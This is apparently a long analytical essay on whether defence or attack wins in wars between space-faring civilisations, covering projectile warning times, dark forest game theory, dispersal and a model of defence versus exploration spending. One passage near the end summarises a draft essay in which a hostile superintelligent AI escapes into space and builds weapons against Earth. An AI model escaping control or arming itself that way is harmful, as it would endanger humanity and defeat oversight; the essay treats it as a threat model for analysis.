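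The projectile would also be slower than light, so the defender could see it coming. Wiblin gives a maximum warning of 250,000 years at this speed, but the flight takes about 2.78 million years and light takes 2.5 million, so the maximum would be nearly 280,000. The table shows how quickly the warning shrinks for faster projectiles and shorter distances, assuming the defender sees the launch.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Energy per kilogram (megatons of TNT) | Warning from 2.5 million light years | Warning from 10 light years |
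|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28 | 278,000 years | 13 months |
| 99% | 131 | 25,000 years | 37 days |
| 99.9% | 459 | 2,500 years | 4 days |

A cold, dark projectile might escape notice for most of its journey. But a defender who first spotted one at a distance of 1,000 light years, moving at 90% of light speed, would still have 111 years to act.

The defender can give the projectile a slight push instead of destroying it. Changing its sideways velocity by one metre per second a century before impact would make it miss by about three million kilometres, eight times the distance to the Moon. The projectile could steer back, so the defender would also have to blind its sensors, damage its engine or keep pushing until its fuel ran out. Lasers built for other purposes could do all of this.

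The review questions whether deflection would take little energy. It estimates that deflecting a million-tonne projectile only one light hour from its target would take about 10²⁰ joules. Even if that estimate is right, this is about a millionth of the energy the attacker had to give the projectile, and collectors around a star like the Sun would gather it in less than a microsecond.

This millionfold difference is the best physical evidence for a defensive advantage, but the full offence-defence balance also includes the resources needed for telescopes, for lasers that stand idle for millions of years, and for keeping everything on the move. An attacker could make detection harder by sending decoys or by splitting each projectile into thousands of pieces. Splitting wouldn't increase the total push needed to deflect them, but the defender would have to find and track every piece. Wiblin describes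 networks of sensors reaching far outside the galaxy, and clouds of dust that would make incoming projectiles glow. Nobody knows how well these would work against an equally advanced attacker.

Invasion fleets are easier to defend against because they have to slow down. A braking rocket points its exhaust towards the defender, and Wiblin expects this to keep the fleet visible for thousands of years. The fleet would also have to carry its braking fuel all the way. A magnetic sail could avoid that by dragging against the thin gas between galaxies, but the sail would glow too, according to the review. Any ships that survived would face an established civilisation while their own supplies were millions of light years away.

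A more worrying invader is a single self-replicating probe that slips through during a bombardment and starts building weapons inside the galaxy. This is probably the defence's weak point, if it has one. Because the attacker would need only one probe to succeed, the defender would have to find nearly every one before it could multiply, while under attack and for as long as the war lasted.

Despite this, Wiblin expects an attacker to use up far more resources than it could gain by conquest. Even a machine whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would end up with more by staying in its own territory.

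### When the defender loses its advantage

The result applies only to civilisations that have prepared. A young civilisation, or a careless one that keeps its industry on planets and around stars, could lose nearly everything in a first strike. Humanity is currently an extreme case, since all its cities are on one planet with a predictable orbit. An established civilisation might therefore be able to destroy newcomers with few resources before they spread out, even if fighting an equal would be ruinous.

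Millidge also assumes that attacker and defender are equally strong. The review is too harsh in calling the argument circular for this reason, because we can also use the ratio of resources needed for attack and defence to work out what an attacker of unequal strength would need. If the ratio were 1,000 to 1, an attacker with a few thousand galaxies could overwhelm a defender that had put all the resources of its one galaxy into defence. The attacker would use about a thousand galaxies' worth of resources to gain one, so gaining resources would be a poor reason to attack.

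Hatred might be a better reason to attack, because an attacker that wants to destroy a civilisation for ideological reasons doesn't need to gain more resources than it uses. Wiblin suggests that such an attacker could often get what it wanted with fewer resources by negotiating, and that a war visible across the universe might bring in other civilisations. Neither consideration would reliably stop a fanatic, and at these distances help could take millions of years to arrive.

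Finally, the defender's advantage grows with distance, so it is smallest among neighbours. A defender has days or months, instead of millennia, to respond to projectiles launched from ten light years away. The effect of distance on beams is more complicated because power also matters. The next table shows how long an attacker at full power would need to burn every place where the earlier habitat might be, given that it shifts its velocity by one kilometre per second and has a metre of rock around it.

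| Attacker's resources | Distance to target (light years) | Age of the attacker's information on impact | Time to burn the whole area |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 10 | 20 years | 3 years |
| A whole galaxy | 2.5 million | 5 million years | 2 years |
| Half the stars in the same galaxy | 50,000 | 100,000 years | 13 hours |

By this measure, two isolated stars threaten each other no more than two galaxies do, because a single star supplies so little power. The dangerous case is a galaxy divided between large factions. Each faction controls billions of stars, and its information about the others is only thousands of years old, so it can search for a habitat over a thousand times faster than an attacker in another galaxy could. If several civilisations settle one galaxy at about the same time, their borders will divide it in this way.

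### Would diverging colonies fight?

Whether anyone would use these weapons is a separate question from what they can do. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, summarised a pessimistic answer in a 2018 article for Nautilus. The argument was inspired by *Dark Skies* (2020), a book by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who also thinks expansion into space could make catastrophe more likely.

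Torres argues that settlers on different worlds will evolve in different directions, and will speed this up by modifying their own bodies and brains. Their languages, religions and politics will also diverge, until they can barely understand one another and may doubt that the others are conscious. They will therefore have little trust in each other, which creates what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. One side arms itself in case of attack, its neighbour sees the weapons as a threat and arms in response, and both become less safe even if neither wants a war.

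The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people could escape this situation by submitting to a powerful state, which he called Leviathan. Torres argues that distance rules this out in space, because police would arrive too late to be useful. A ship travelling at a quarter of light speed would need about 80 years to reach a planet 20 light years away, and news of its arrival would take another 20 years to return.

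Deterrence would fail too, in Torres's view, because a victim with billions of possible enemies couldn't tell whom to retaliate against. Defences have often lagged behind weapons, and if a weapon were terrible enough, one such lag could be fatal. Even a peaceful civilisation might therefore strike first as a precaution.

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who also wrote *Against the Empire*, disputes nearly every step of Torres's argument. He points out that it treats very different distances alike. Messages within the Solar System take hours at most. Messages between nearby stars take years or decades, comparable to communication in ancient empires. Only colonies thousands of light years apart would be as isolated as the argument requires.

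Ćirković also argues that defenders of a planetary system would have an overwhelming advantage in reconnaissance, supplies and the ability to concentrate their forces, unless the attacker had far better technology. If they were losing, they could destroy whatever the attacker had come for. Plunder would make little sense while undefended stars remained. Even if settlers had taken 99% of the Milky Way's stars, about 2.5 billion would be left, based on Newman and Sagan's total. Religious or political zeal might still motivate an attack, but Ćirković expects zealots to find it easier to send messages than armies.

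Some of the weapons Torres describes are also hard to take seriously. Ćirković calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6×10⁵⁰ joules, the energy equivalent of the mass of over 3,000 Suns. Collecting that much starlight would take nearly half a million years at Ord's figure for the galaxy's output. But an attacker could kill everyone on a galaxy's planets with far less energy. Torres also mentions the speculation that a particle accelerator might trigger a change in empty space that destroys everything it reaches. No boundary defence could stop that, but selection couldn't favour its use either, because the attacker would die too.

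Ćirković's other main argument is that aggression is a product of natural selection, which civilisations will leave behind once they no longer reproduce biologically. This is much weaker than his argument about logistics. Selection doesn't require biology, and he relies on it himself later in the same paper, when he argues that a machine devoted to building spaceships would defeat one devoted to paperclips, and would be more likely to leave descendants and fill the universe with its values. If that is right, machines devoted to winning wars might also spread, at least where wars can be won.

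In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher reconstructs Torres's argument and finds that it shows only that nobody could guarantee peace in space, not that war is likely. He thinks isolation would make conflict less likely, because colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about. That seems right for early settlement, but both his point and Ćirković's point about undefended stars become less convincing as the empty stars run out. In a full galaxy, the case for peace would rest mainly on the resources an attack would consume.

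### Arguments that space favours attack

Some military writers think attackers have the advantage in space. Kleitz (2025, *In Defense of Space Offense*) argues that defenders in space lose the nearby supplies, concealment and fortified positions that help them on Earth. Space also lacks most of the things that wear down an offensive on land. Kleitz concludes that a country under attack in space should defend itself by counterattacking immediately. The strategist Colin Gray, quoted in The Space Review, gave similar reasons why attack might appear stronger in space, including the lack of terrain and the small number of valuable targets.

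These arguments concern satellites around the Earth. A country's satellites are few, fragile and on predictable orbits, much like the careless civilisation described above. They are supplied from the ground, so the defender has no special advantage in replacing lost satellites. In a war between stars, only the defender would have its factories nearby.

Even in orbit, the balance may depend on how the defender arranges its forces. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, calls the belief that space favours attack a misperception that is driving an arms race. Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the advantage to the defence. These constellations are a small, present-day version of Millidge's fog.

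*Colder wars* (Branwen, 2009) considers a war between larger powers in space and concludes, contrary to Millidge, that attackers have the advantage. Planets can't retreat or hide, an attacker could send asteroids from any direction, and the victim might never learn who had sent them. Striking first becomes tempting when attacks are simultaneous, devastating, impossible to block and hard to detect in advance. The two views can largely be reconciled, because most of these conditions hold for a civilisation on planets but few hold for one that has dispersed into moving habitats. A civilisation therefore has to build its defensive advantage and keep spending resources to maintain it.

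The philosopher Joe Carlsmith said in a July 2025 talk that people often tell him they are confident that war in space favours defence, and that their confidence surprises him. If they are wrong, he worries about arms races with Locusts. Most rivals would prefer to disarm together and use their resources for something else. Locusts would gain nothing from an agreement to hold back, so their neighbours would have to keep up with them.

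One commenter on the talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%. No calculation supports that number, but it seems reasonable for wars between galaxies. The chance is probably lower for wars between factions within one galaxy, because defenders would get less warning and attackers could aim their beams more accurately.

### What each balance would do to spending

*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models how military spending changes as the advantage moves from defence to attack. Two equal states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The winner of a war eliminates the loser, takes its resources and never needs weapons again.

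When defence is very strong, both states stay at peace with few arms. As attacking becomes easier, they need more arms to deter each other, until deterrence fails and they fight. In wartime they arm most heavily when neither attack nor defence has an advantage, because extra forces then affect the outcome most. If the attacker's advantage grows further, striking first starts to matter more than the size of one's forces, so spending falls again. Wars also become shorter and more decisive.

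Decisive wars can end the competition. China's Warring States fought for over 250 years, until better siege technology and military organisation helped the state of Qin conquer the rest in nine years. Similarly, a region of space where attackers had a large advantage might soon belong to a single power.

Selection would act differently in each case. If defence takes few resources, as Hanson assumes, selection creates a minimum that every survivor meets, but hardly any pressure to exceed it. Suppose that spending 0.1% of its resources on defence makes a civilisation secure. Selection would remove those that spent less, but one that spent 10% would survive no more often than one that spent 0.1%, and would have less left for growth, repairs or anything else that might help it last.

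When attack and defence are nearly balanced, each extra unit of defence makes survival noticeably more likely. Civilisations that put more into defence would outlast the others, and their neighbours would have to do the same or disappear. As in the deterrence model, heavily armed civilisations are most plausible in this case. If attack is overwhelmingly strong, extra defences are again useless, and selection would favour striking first, hiding, or keeping copies in places the attacker can't find.

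Civilisations' beliefs about the balance could also affect their spending. Townsend (2018), in *Space*, describes how beliefs about whether attack or defence is stronger shape military doctrine, which then determines what armed forces buy. Governments have often overrated attack. Austria-Hungary expected a quick victory over Serbia in 1914, as Iraq did over Iran in 1980, and both got long wars. A civilisation that made the same mistake about a neighbour millions of light years away would not find out for millions of years. Until then, it might spend far more on weapons than its safety required.

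If defence takes few resources, the race for unclaimed territory matters more than what happens at the borders afterwards. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that if star systems are very easy to defend, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. The owners might trade or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. After providing for their defence, they could spend nearly all of their resources on research, or do none, without losing a star to their neighbours.

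## How defence would shape a civilisation: size, dispersal and hiding

A civilisation can also make itself safer by merging with its neighbours so that they share one border, scattering so that no single attack can destroy it, or staying so quiet that nobody attacks. The geometry and signal delays involved can be calculated exactly, but the arguments about hiding are much less secure because they rest on game theory and on analogies with ecology and the Cold War.

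### Why borders favour large territories

A spherical territory of radius r has a border of 4πr² and a volume of (4/3)πr³, so it has 3/r units of border for every unit of volume. If eight equal spheres merge into one, the new sphere has eight times the volume of each old one, so its radius is twice as large and its border four times as large. The merger therefore halves the total border that needs defending. In general, merging n equal spheres divides their total border by the cube root of n.

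If there is about one star per cubic parsec, as Newman and Sagan's spacing implies, a sphere with a radius of 10 light years holds about 120 stars, and each has to supply the defences for about 10 square light years of border. A sphere with a radius of 100 light years holds about 120,000 stars, and each has to supply the defences for only about one square light year. The larger territory can therefore match its smaller neighbour's defences at every point with a tenth of the effort per star.

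Merging territories shortens their borders by a different amount when they span the thickness of a galaxy. *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) treats the Milky Way as a disc with a radius of 50,000 light years and a thickness of 1,000. A territory much wider than 1,000 light years would reach both faces of the disc and meet its neighbours only around its rim. Merging just four such territories of equal size would halve the total length of their rims.

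These calculations assume that attackers have to cross the border, and that a breakthrough exposes only the territory nearby. If an attacker who broke through anywhere could take everything, each stretch of border would have to deter an attack on the whole territory. Doubling the radius would then multiply the prize by eight and the border by four, so defending eight times the territory would take 32 times the resources. Internal defences could contain a breakthrough, but they would use up some of the saving.

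Signal delay also limits what a large territory can do as a unit. Light crosses Neptune's orbit in 8.3 hours, so a headquarters anywhere among the planets could hear of an attack and send orders within a day. Light takes 50,000 years to travel from the centre of the Galaxy to its rim, so a commander at the centre would wait 100,000 years for a reply from the rim.

Defenders would usually have to decide much faster than that. A projectile launched from 10 light years away at 90% of light speed gives 13 months of warning, so a border station could consult a headquarters only if it was within about half a light year. The nearest star to the Sun is eight times that far away. Each star system would therefore have to decide for itself how to fight, and merging would leave less border to defend only while the members felt no need to guard against one another. If the eight merged territories came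 to distrust one another and fortified their old boundaries, they would have as much border to defend as before.

Millidge's *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) estimates that probes travelling at 90% of light speed could settle galaxies out to about 15 billion light years. Settlers more than about 7.5 billion light years away could never get a message back to their home galaxy, because the space between would expand too quickly. Seven-eighths of the settled volume lies beyond that distance, so most of such a civilisation would split up permanently, even if a shared border would help its defence.

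### What scattering would do to thought

A civilisation scattered across the fog of moving habitats described earlier would be very hard to destroy from another galaxy. But Millidge acknowledges that scattering would slow communication, which would limit large, fast minds because their parts must exchange information quickly. This is the most direct way defence might reduce intelligence.

If two parts of a mind are a distance d apart, a message and its reply take at least 2d/c, where c is the speed of light. The table shows how many of these exchanges can fit into a year, and how long a million take if each depends on the one before.

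| Distance between the parts | Exchanges per year | Time for a million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilometre | 4.7 trillion | 7 seconds |
| Width of the Earth | 370 million | 24 hours |
| Earth to the Sun | 32,000 | 32 years |
| Across Neptune's orbit | 530 | 1,900 years |
| 10 light years | 1 every 20 years | 20 million years |
| Across the Galaxy | 1 every 200,000 years | 200 billion years |

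If ten billion habitats were spread evenly through Korhonen's disc, neighbours would be about nine light years apart, and a message and its reply would take about 18 years. With a million times as many habitats, neighbours would still be 34 light days apart and could complete only about five such exchanges a year.

Dispersal would hardly hinder some kinds of thought. Testing a trillion materials takes very little communication, because each habitat can work through its own list and report what it finds. Astronomy would benefit, since telescopes spread over about 100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun could pick out features a kilometre wide in Andromeda. Computers need to be close together when every step of the work depends on what has just happened elsewhere. To simulate a planet's weather, for example, a computer has to update each region from its neighbours at every step, so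 a simulation with a million steps could never usefully run on machines light years apart.

But a single habitat can hold a great deal of thought that depends on fast communication. Fast nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres per second, so they take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a human brain. Light covers 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could have internal delays no longer than a brain's. Much larger minds would be slower even in peacetime, and for one spanning the Galaxy, a signal would take 200,000 years to cross and return. Scattering for defence would mainly rule out minds of intermediate size, such as a planet-sized computer or a swarm of machines around a star. Nobody knows how much a mind would gain by growing from the size of a habitat to the size of a planet.

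Even a planet-sized mind might survive in a secure core that could move. To change its velocity by one kilometre per second, a core as massive as the Earth could throw a three-thousandth of its mass backwards at 1% of light speed. The exhaust would carry about 9×10³³ joules, as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 270 days. If the core did this once every million years for a billion years, it would use up 28% of its mass. These manoeuvres should make it very hard to hit with a beam from another galaxy, since the attacker's information would be five million years old.

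Large cores are also easier to armour, for the same reason that large territories are easier to guard. In the earlier beam calculation, half the stars of a galaxy, firing from 50,000 light years away, needed 13 hours to burn through a metre of rock everywhere a target might be. Burning through 1,000 kilometres would take about 1,500 years. A shell that thick would take up 40% of an Earth-sized core's volume. The core's waste heat would also have to escape through the shell, and guided projectiles could home in on that heat, so the core would need lasers as well as armour.

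A civilisation wouldn't need every core to survive. If it kept copies of its minds elsewhere, an attack on one core would destroy only the work done since the last copy. If the copies were ten light years away, that would be at least ten years' work. Defence would therefore make large, fast minds harder to maintain and probably rarer, but a civilisation that valued them could still have some. They would be hardest to maintain in a galaxy divided between hostile factions, where attackers would have more recent information about their targets.

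### Selection for quiet

A civilisation that nobody noticed might need no other defence. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, argues that selection could favour such civilisations. He supposes that life is fairly common, that species from different planets have met fairly often, and that these meetings have often wiped out species that advertised themselves. The survivors would then be mostly inconspicuous. This selection by persistence requires no foresight. A species that stays quiet because it lacks the "wit, gumption, or interest" to do anything else is as safe as one that hides deliberately.

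Many successful species on Earth live in plain sight, but Kent argues that hiding may matter more in space because inhabited planets are probably very far apart and hard to find unless their inhabitants reveal themselves. A species that stays quiet might avoid competition altogether.

Kent argues that attackers also make themselves conspicuous, because when a noisy planet falls silent, observers may guess that somebody has taken it and start searching nearby. An attacker could make its victims appear to have destroyed themselves, but several such disasters in one region would arouse suspicion. If fear of being noticed deterred every attacker, however, noisy species would be safe and selection for quiet would stop. Kent therefore expects a mixture of strategies, in which conspicuous species are rare but not absent, though he admits this may not be the most likely outcome.

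A hidden species that wanted only to be left alone could still have a reason to destroy a noisy neighbour, because the noise might attract predators to the area. Kent also suggests that a species may be able to settle only so much territory safely, and that humanity should consider living indefinitely on the resources of the Solar System.

As that advice shows, hiding conflicts directly with expansion. Suppose a million civilisations hide at one star each, while another million expand and attackers destroy all but one of them. If the survivor settles a billion stars, it will hold a thousand times as many as all the hidden civilisations combined. Selection would therefore favour hiding only if attackers destroyed almost every civilisation that expanded. Sagan and Newman's theory that violent societies destroy themselves has the same weakness, because it too allows almost no exceptions.

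### The dark forest

The best-known version of this idea takes its name from Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*. The novel assumes that survival is every civilisation's first need, and that civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter stays the same. Two civilisations that discover each other cannot be sure of each other's intentions, and the weaker one might advance suddenly and become a threat. The novel concludes that a civilisation should destroy any other it finds and avoid being found.

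Sudden advances would be especially dangerous to anyone travelling at almost the speed of light. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a ship so fast that time aboard runs 10,000 times slower than in the Galaxy around it. If it were heading towards the Earth, its crew would see the whole history of human civilisation, from hunter-gatherers to the Voyager probes, in less than a year. They could not easily dodge an attack, because a ship with an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared could move sideways by less than 50,000 kilometres, about four times the width of the Earth, in a year of galactic time. This gives such travellers a strong motive to hide, or to send out probes that destroy potential enemies.

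*A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) argues that civilisations around different stars couldn't reassure each other by talking. The argument draws on an influential view in the philosophy of language, that words get their meaning from how people use them in context. People can learn an unfamiliar language by watching its speakers and interacting with them, but signals between stars arrive without context, and replies take years or centuries. The two sides might therefore fall into a "Hobbesian trap", in which each attacks out of fear that the other will.

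A simple game shows how this can happen even when both sides would prefer peace. Suppose each side gets 10 points if neither strikes and 3 if both do. If only one strikes, it gets 8 and the other gets nothing. Let p be the probability that the other side strikes. Holding back is worth 10(1 − p) on average and striking is worth 8(1 − p) + 3p, so striking is better whenever p is above 40%. Game theorists call striking the risk-dominant strategy because it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to strike or hold back. The numbers are invented, and if striking alone earned less than 7 points, peace would be risk-dominant instead.

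In a later, more hopeful reply, *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that there are many others we haven't seen. Since none of them has attacked us, something may be restraining them. If both sides reasoned this way, each would think an attack unlikely and they would avoid the trap. However, Jebari and Asker don't establish what the restraint would be, and a civilisation might hesitate to rely on it.

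Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined 16 treatments of this decision and found that ten assume everyone involved is known. In Dam's own model, a civilisation that has found another can strike, collaborate or do neither, and unseen parties may respond by helping it, attacking it or striking the other civilisation. Let m be the extra time it expects to survive by striking if no unseen party acts, a its chance of surviving each step when nobody attacks it, and n the number of steps after the first. Striking is certain to remain the better bet, whatever else the civilisation believes, only if the probability that an unseen party acts is no more than

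m / (m + a(n − 1))

Dam's example is a neighbour known to attack at every opportunity. If a is 0.9 and there are two later steps, striking raises the expected survival time from 1.91 steps to 2.63, so m is 0.72 and the threshold is 44.5%. With 200 later steps, the threshold falls to 3.9%.

Above the threshold, striking may still be right, but some belief about the unseen parties would make it wrong. The same is true of holding back, whose threshold is also below one half. Dam's result is therefore a good reason to distrust any confident argument for striking first. It doesn't show that a frightened civilisation would hold back, and the theorem doesn't cover a civilisation that knows every alternative would destroy it.

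### Would striking first work?

Korhonen uses the history of nuclear deterrence to argue that attacking another civilisation would be a dangerous gamble. An attacker would escape punishment only if it identified every important target, hit them all hard enough, permanently destroyed the victim's ability to retaliate, and had no other civilisation to fear. If it were 95% confident of each condition, and the conditions were independent, it would still face an 18.5% chance of punishment. At 90% confidence, the chance would be 34%.

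An attacker would find it hard to justify high confidence at these distances. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through Korhonen's disc, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart, and an attacker's information would be at least 400 years out of date when its weapons arrived. The victim might have founded colonies in the meantime, which could act as witnesses or take revenge. Even 5,000 survivors, growing at 1% a year, would number seven billion in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen gives 700 years, which would require 2% growth.) An apparently primitive civilisation might also be a decoy, set up by an advanced one to expose aggressors.

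The comparison with the Cold War has limits. A nuclear power usually knows who its enemies are and where they live, but as Branwen pointed out, the victim of an attack in space may not. Scattering would weaken deterrence further, because an attacker whose population lived in moving habitats would have less to fear from retaliation.

But scattering also removes much of the reason to strike first, because a civilisation that can survive an attack doesn't need to destroy every neighbour that might launch one. Wiblin expects a stable patchwork of galaxies rather than the universal fear of the dark forest. The dark forest argument applies better to young civilisations. Korhonen thinks the most threatening neighbour may be one confined to a single star system, because it is vulnerable enough to be afraid and may already be able to build fast probes. By his figures, a two-tonne probe travelling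 at half the speed of light would carry about as much energy as all the world's nuclear weapons.

### Could a civilisation stay hidden?

A planet with life on it can be detected long before anyone there builds a radio. The Earth's atmosphere has been rich in oxygen for hundreds of millions of years, and an advanced civilisation with good telescopes could have detected that oxygen from anywhere in the Galaxy. According to *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026), if technological civilisations have been common, it is odd that life here has evolved for billions of years without obvious interference. The paper concludes that either such civilisations have been very rare, or they are deliberately hiding from us, an idea known as the zoo hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, they would be hiding for our benefit rather than out of fear.

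The Earth's survival is good evidence against nearby civilisations that destroy all life they find, though weaker than it looks, because an attack in the distant past would have left nobody here to notice. It is much weaker evidence against civilisations that attack only technological species, because strong radio signals from the Earth are only about a century old. Only an attacker within about 50 light years could have detected one and hit us by now. Korhonen replies that waiting for a species to develop technology would be a poor strategy for a hostile civilisation, since it could have stationed weapons at every star long before.

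Expansion would be even harder to hide than life. Dam's model assumes that anything able to attack takes up space and can't be perfectly cold, so others could in principle detect it. A civilisation that collected all of a star's light would have to give off the same power as heat. It could make that heat less noticeable by radiating it at a lower temperature, but cutting the temperature to a tenth would take 10,000 times the radiating surface. It could also direct the heat away from a known rival, but not from rivals it hadn't found.

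Silence is weak evidence that civilisations are hiding, because the sky could look just as quiet if none of them had anything to fear. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) argues for a more mundane explanation, in which limits on technology restrict both the signs a civilisation gives off and its motives for exploring the Galaxy.

A civilisation that hides could still be intelligent and curious. Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that survival will be one of a civilisation's goals whatever it ultimately wants, and a civilisation that wants to survive has good reason to keep watching its surroundings. It can do that with telescopes without giving away their position. Even while hiding, it could use a millionth of its star's output, which would be tens of millions of times as much power as humanity uses, and the dust around some stars gives off more heat than that.

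## Whether exploration survives under threat

A civilisation can't use the same energy for both defence and research. How much research it should give up for safety depends on how dangerous its neighbours are, how well its defences work and how much it gains from research. The model below illustrates how these factors interact. Its numbers are invented, because nobody has data on any of the three.

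### A model of the trade-off

Suppose a lineage with many settlements spends a share d of its resources on defence and the rest on exploration. Exploration makes the lineage grow, for example by finding ways to support more settlements with the same matter and energy. Meanwhile, rivals destroy some of the settlements. The lineage's net growth rate is

g(1 − d) − h·e^(−kd)

where

- g is the return on exploration, meaning how fast the lineage would grow if it spent everything on exploration and nobody attacked it.
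- h is the undefended hazard, the rate at which rivals would destroy settlements that had no defences.
- k is the effectiveness of defence. At k = 10, every extra tenth of the budget spent on defence cuts the remaining losses by 63%.

Lineages that choose the value of d with the highest net growth will gradually outnumber the others. Shifting a little more of the budget into defence costs growth at a rate g and prevents losses at a rate kh·e^(−kd). The best share, d*, is where these are equal, which gives

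d* = ln(kh/g)/k

If kh is no greater than g, even the first unit of defence takes away at least as much growth as it saves, so the best share for defence is zero.

Suppose g is 2% per century and k is 10. If h is 5%, then kh/g is 25, and the lineage should spend about 32% of its budget on defence. Its losses fall to 0.2% per century, and it grows by about 1.2% instead of shrinking by 3%. If h is only 0.2%, it should spend nothing on defence.

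The best share for defence rises slowly with danger. Each doubling of h adds about 7 percentage points, so a tenfold increase, from 5% to 50%, raises the share only from 32% to 55%. The share would reach 90% only if an undefended settlement lasted about six years on average. At that point the lineage would stop growing, and any further danger would make it shrink. In general, if a lineage needs defences and isn't shrinking, the best division leaves at least 1/k of the budget for exploration, because only exploration makes up for losses in the model.

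Better defences can lower the share spent on them. The table shows how the best choice changes with k when g is 2% and h is 5%.

| Effectiveness of defence (k) | Best share for defence | Remaining losses per century | Net growth per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 5% | −3% |
| 1 | 92% | 2% | −1.8% |
| 2 | 80% | 1% | −0.6% |
| 5 | 51% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 32% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 6% | 0.02% | 1.9% |

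As in the earlier deterrence model, lineages devote the largest share of their resources to defence when it is moderately effective, because useless defence isn't worth having and a small share is enough when defence is very effective. The lineages with the largest shares are shrinking. With these values of g and h, a lineage can maintain its numbers only if k is above about 3, and its best share is then at most two-thirds, so selection favours a larger share only where every lineage is in decline.

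The model fits a scattered lineage better than a civilisation with only one home, which a single attack could destroy. It also treats the danger as fixed, but in the contests described earlier, each side responds to the other's spending.

### Research as a means of defence

The model's most doubtful assumption is that research does nothing for security, because research can produce better weapons, better sensors and earlier warning of an attack.

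Suppose instead that defences work only as well as the knowledge behind them, so that k is 20(1 − d) rather than a fixed number. A civilisation that spent its whole budget on defence would then get no protection, because its rivals would have found ways round its defences. Protection depends on d(1 − d), which is largest when d is one half, so no level of danger would justify spending more than half the budget on defence. With g at 2% and h at 5%, the best share is about 21%. If the danger were ten times as great, the best share would be 39%.

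Rivals do research too, so a civilisation may have to keep discovering things just to stay as safe as it was. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen named this kind of situation after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. In the original model, suppose rivals invent something that halves k from 10 to 5. If a lineage kept spending 32% of its resources on defence, its losses would rise from 0.2% to 1% per century. Even if it adjusted its budget, its growth would fall by about half. It could spend up to 28% of its resources on research that only kept its defences up to date and still do better than if it had fallen behind.

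*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a short draft essay, makes a similar argument about a conflict between superintelligent AIs. The defending AIs answer to institutions such as governments and police forces, which may have no wish or mandate to settle space. In the essay's scenario, a hostile AI escapes into space and uses resources there to build a laser with a beam wider than the Earth, or to steer a large meteorite towards it. Defenders confined to the Earth might be unable to stop either. The essay concludes that if more resources can give someone a decisive advantage, defenders must use enough of them to beat any weapon that an enemy could build from the rest. It proposes the same rule for science, where defenders must discover enough to protect themselves from any weapon based on what they have not discovered.

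One commenter objected that huge structures in space are fragile, so defenders on Earth could wreck the laser with a projectile that took far fewer resources to build. The reply was that the AI could build its weapon farther away. That may be true, but the distance would also give the defenders more warning.

The essay's rule about resources is an argument for expansion rather than exploration, and it would no longer apply once all resources were claimed. Its rule about science could support exploration for much longer, because a civilisation can't know what undiscovered science would allow. It would have to keep looking until it had good reason to think that nothing dangerous was left to discover.

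A civilisation under threat has good reason to study subjects with possible military uses, such as optics, materials and its neighbours' movements, and less reason to study the evolution of extinct beetles. But the uses of research are hard to predict. Nuclear fission was discovered in 1938 through experiments on what happens when neutrons strike uranium, and within seven years the United States had used it to destroy two cities. A civilisation that funded only obvious weapons research might therefore miss the most important discoveries.

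### If there is little left to discover

The Red Queen argument fails if technology reaches its limits. Hanson assumes that after a million years of searching, the technology useful for colonisation "no longer improves much" and is almost equally available to everyone. He assumes this partly because nobody can foresee important inventions even a few economic doublings ahead, so the only way to say anything about so distant a future is to suppose that our descendants have reached limits we can already identify.

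Arithmetic gives some support to the assumption. Hanson estimates that the economy currently doubles every 15 years. A million years at that pace would multiply it by a number with about 20,000 digits, far more than the number of atoms in the reachable universe. Growth therefore has to stop, but a civilisation with a fixed income could still make discoveries, for example by learning new mathematics or studying other forms of life.

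The limits would also change who could threaten whom. Hanson points out that while the region near the Earth is still innovating rapidly, it can send out richer and more advanced colonists to overrun those who left earlier. This advantage disappears as innovation slows. Research therefore contributes most to defence before technology matures, and could contribute almost nothing afterwards.

In the original model, this would mean a fall in g. With h at 5% and k at 10, reducing g from 2% to 0.2% would raise the best share for defence from 32% to 55%, and below about 0.002% the best share would be 100%. This is the model's strongest support for the pessimistic view that selection favours defence over curiosity. However, it depends on each extra unit of defence continuing to reduce losses, which wouldn't happen if a modest amount of defence made a settlement completely secure.

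Mature technology also wouldn't end the need to watch the neighbours, because what a civilisation knew about them would still go out of date.

### Why exploration may lose before then

A civilisation might also stop exploring too early. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguishes exploration (searching and experimenting) from exploitation (refining what an organisation already knows how to do). Exploitation usually brings quick and fairly certain rewards, while the benefits of exploration arrive later, are less certain and often go to someone else. An organisation that learns from experience therefore tends to practise what it does well, and as it improves, experiments become less attractive. March argues that this can work in the short run but be self-destructive in the long run.

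A civilisation defending itself could easily fall into the trap of exploitation, improving what it already has and neglecting exploration, although defence does not require this. A slightly thicker wall gives a predictable benefit, while a new theory of gravity may give none for a thousand years.

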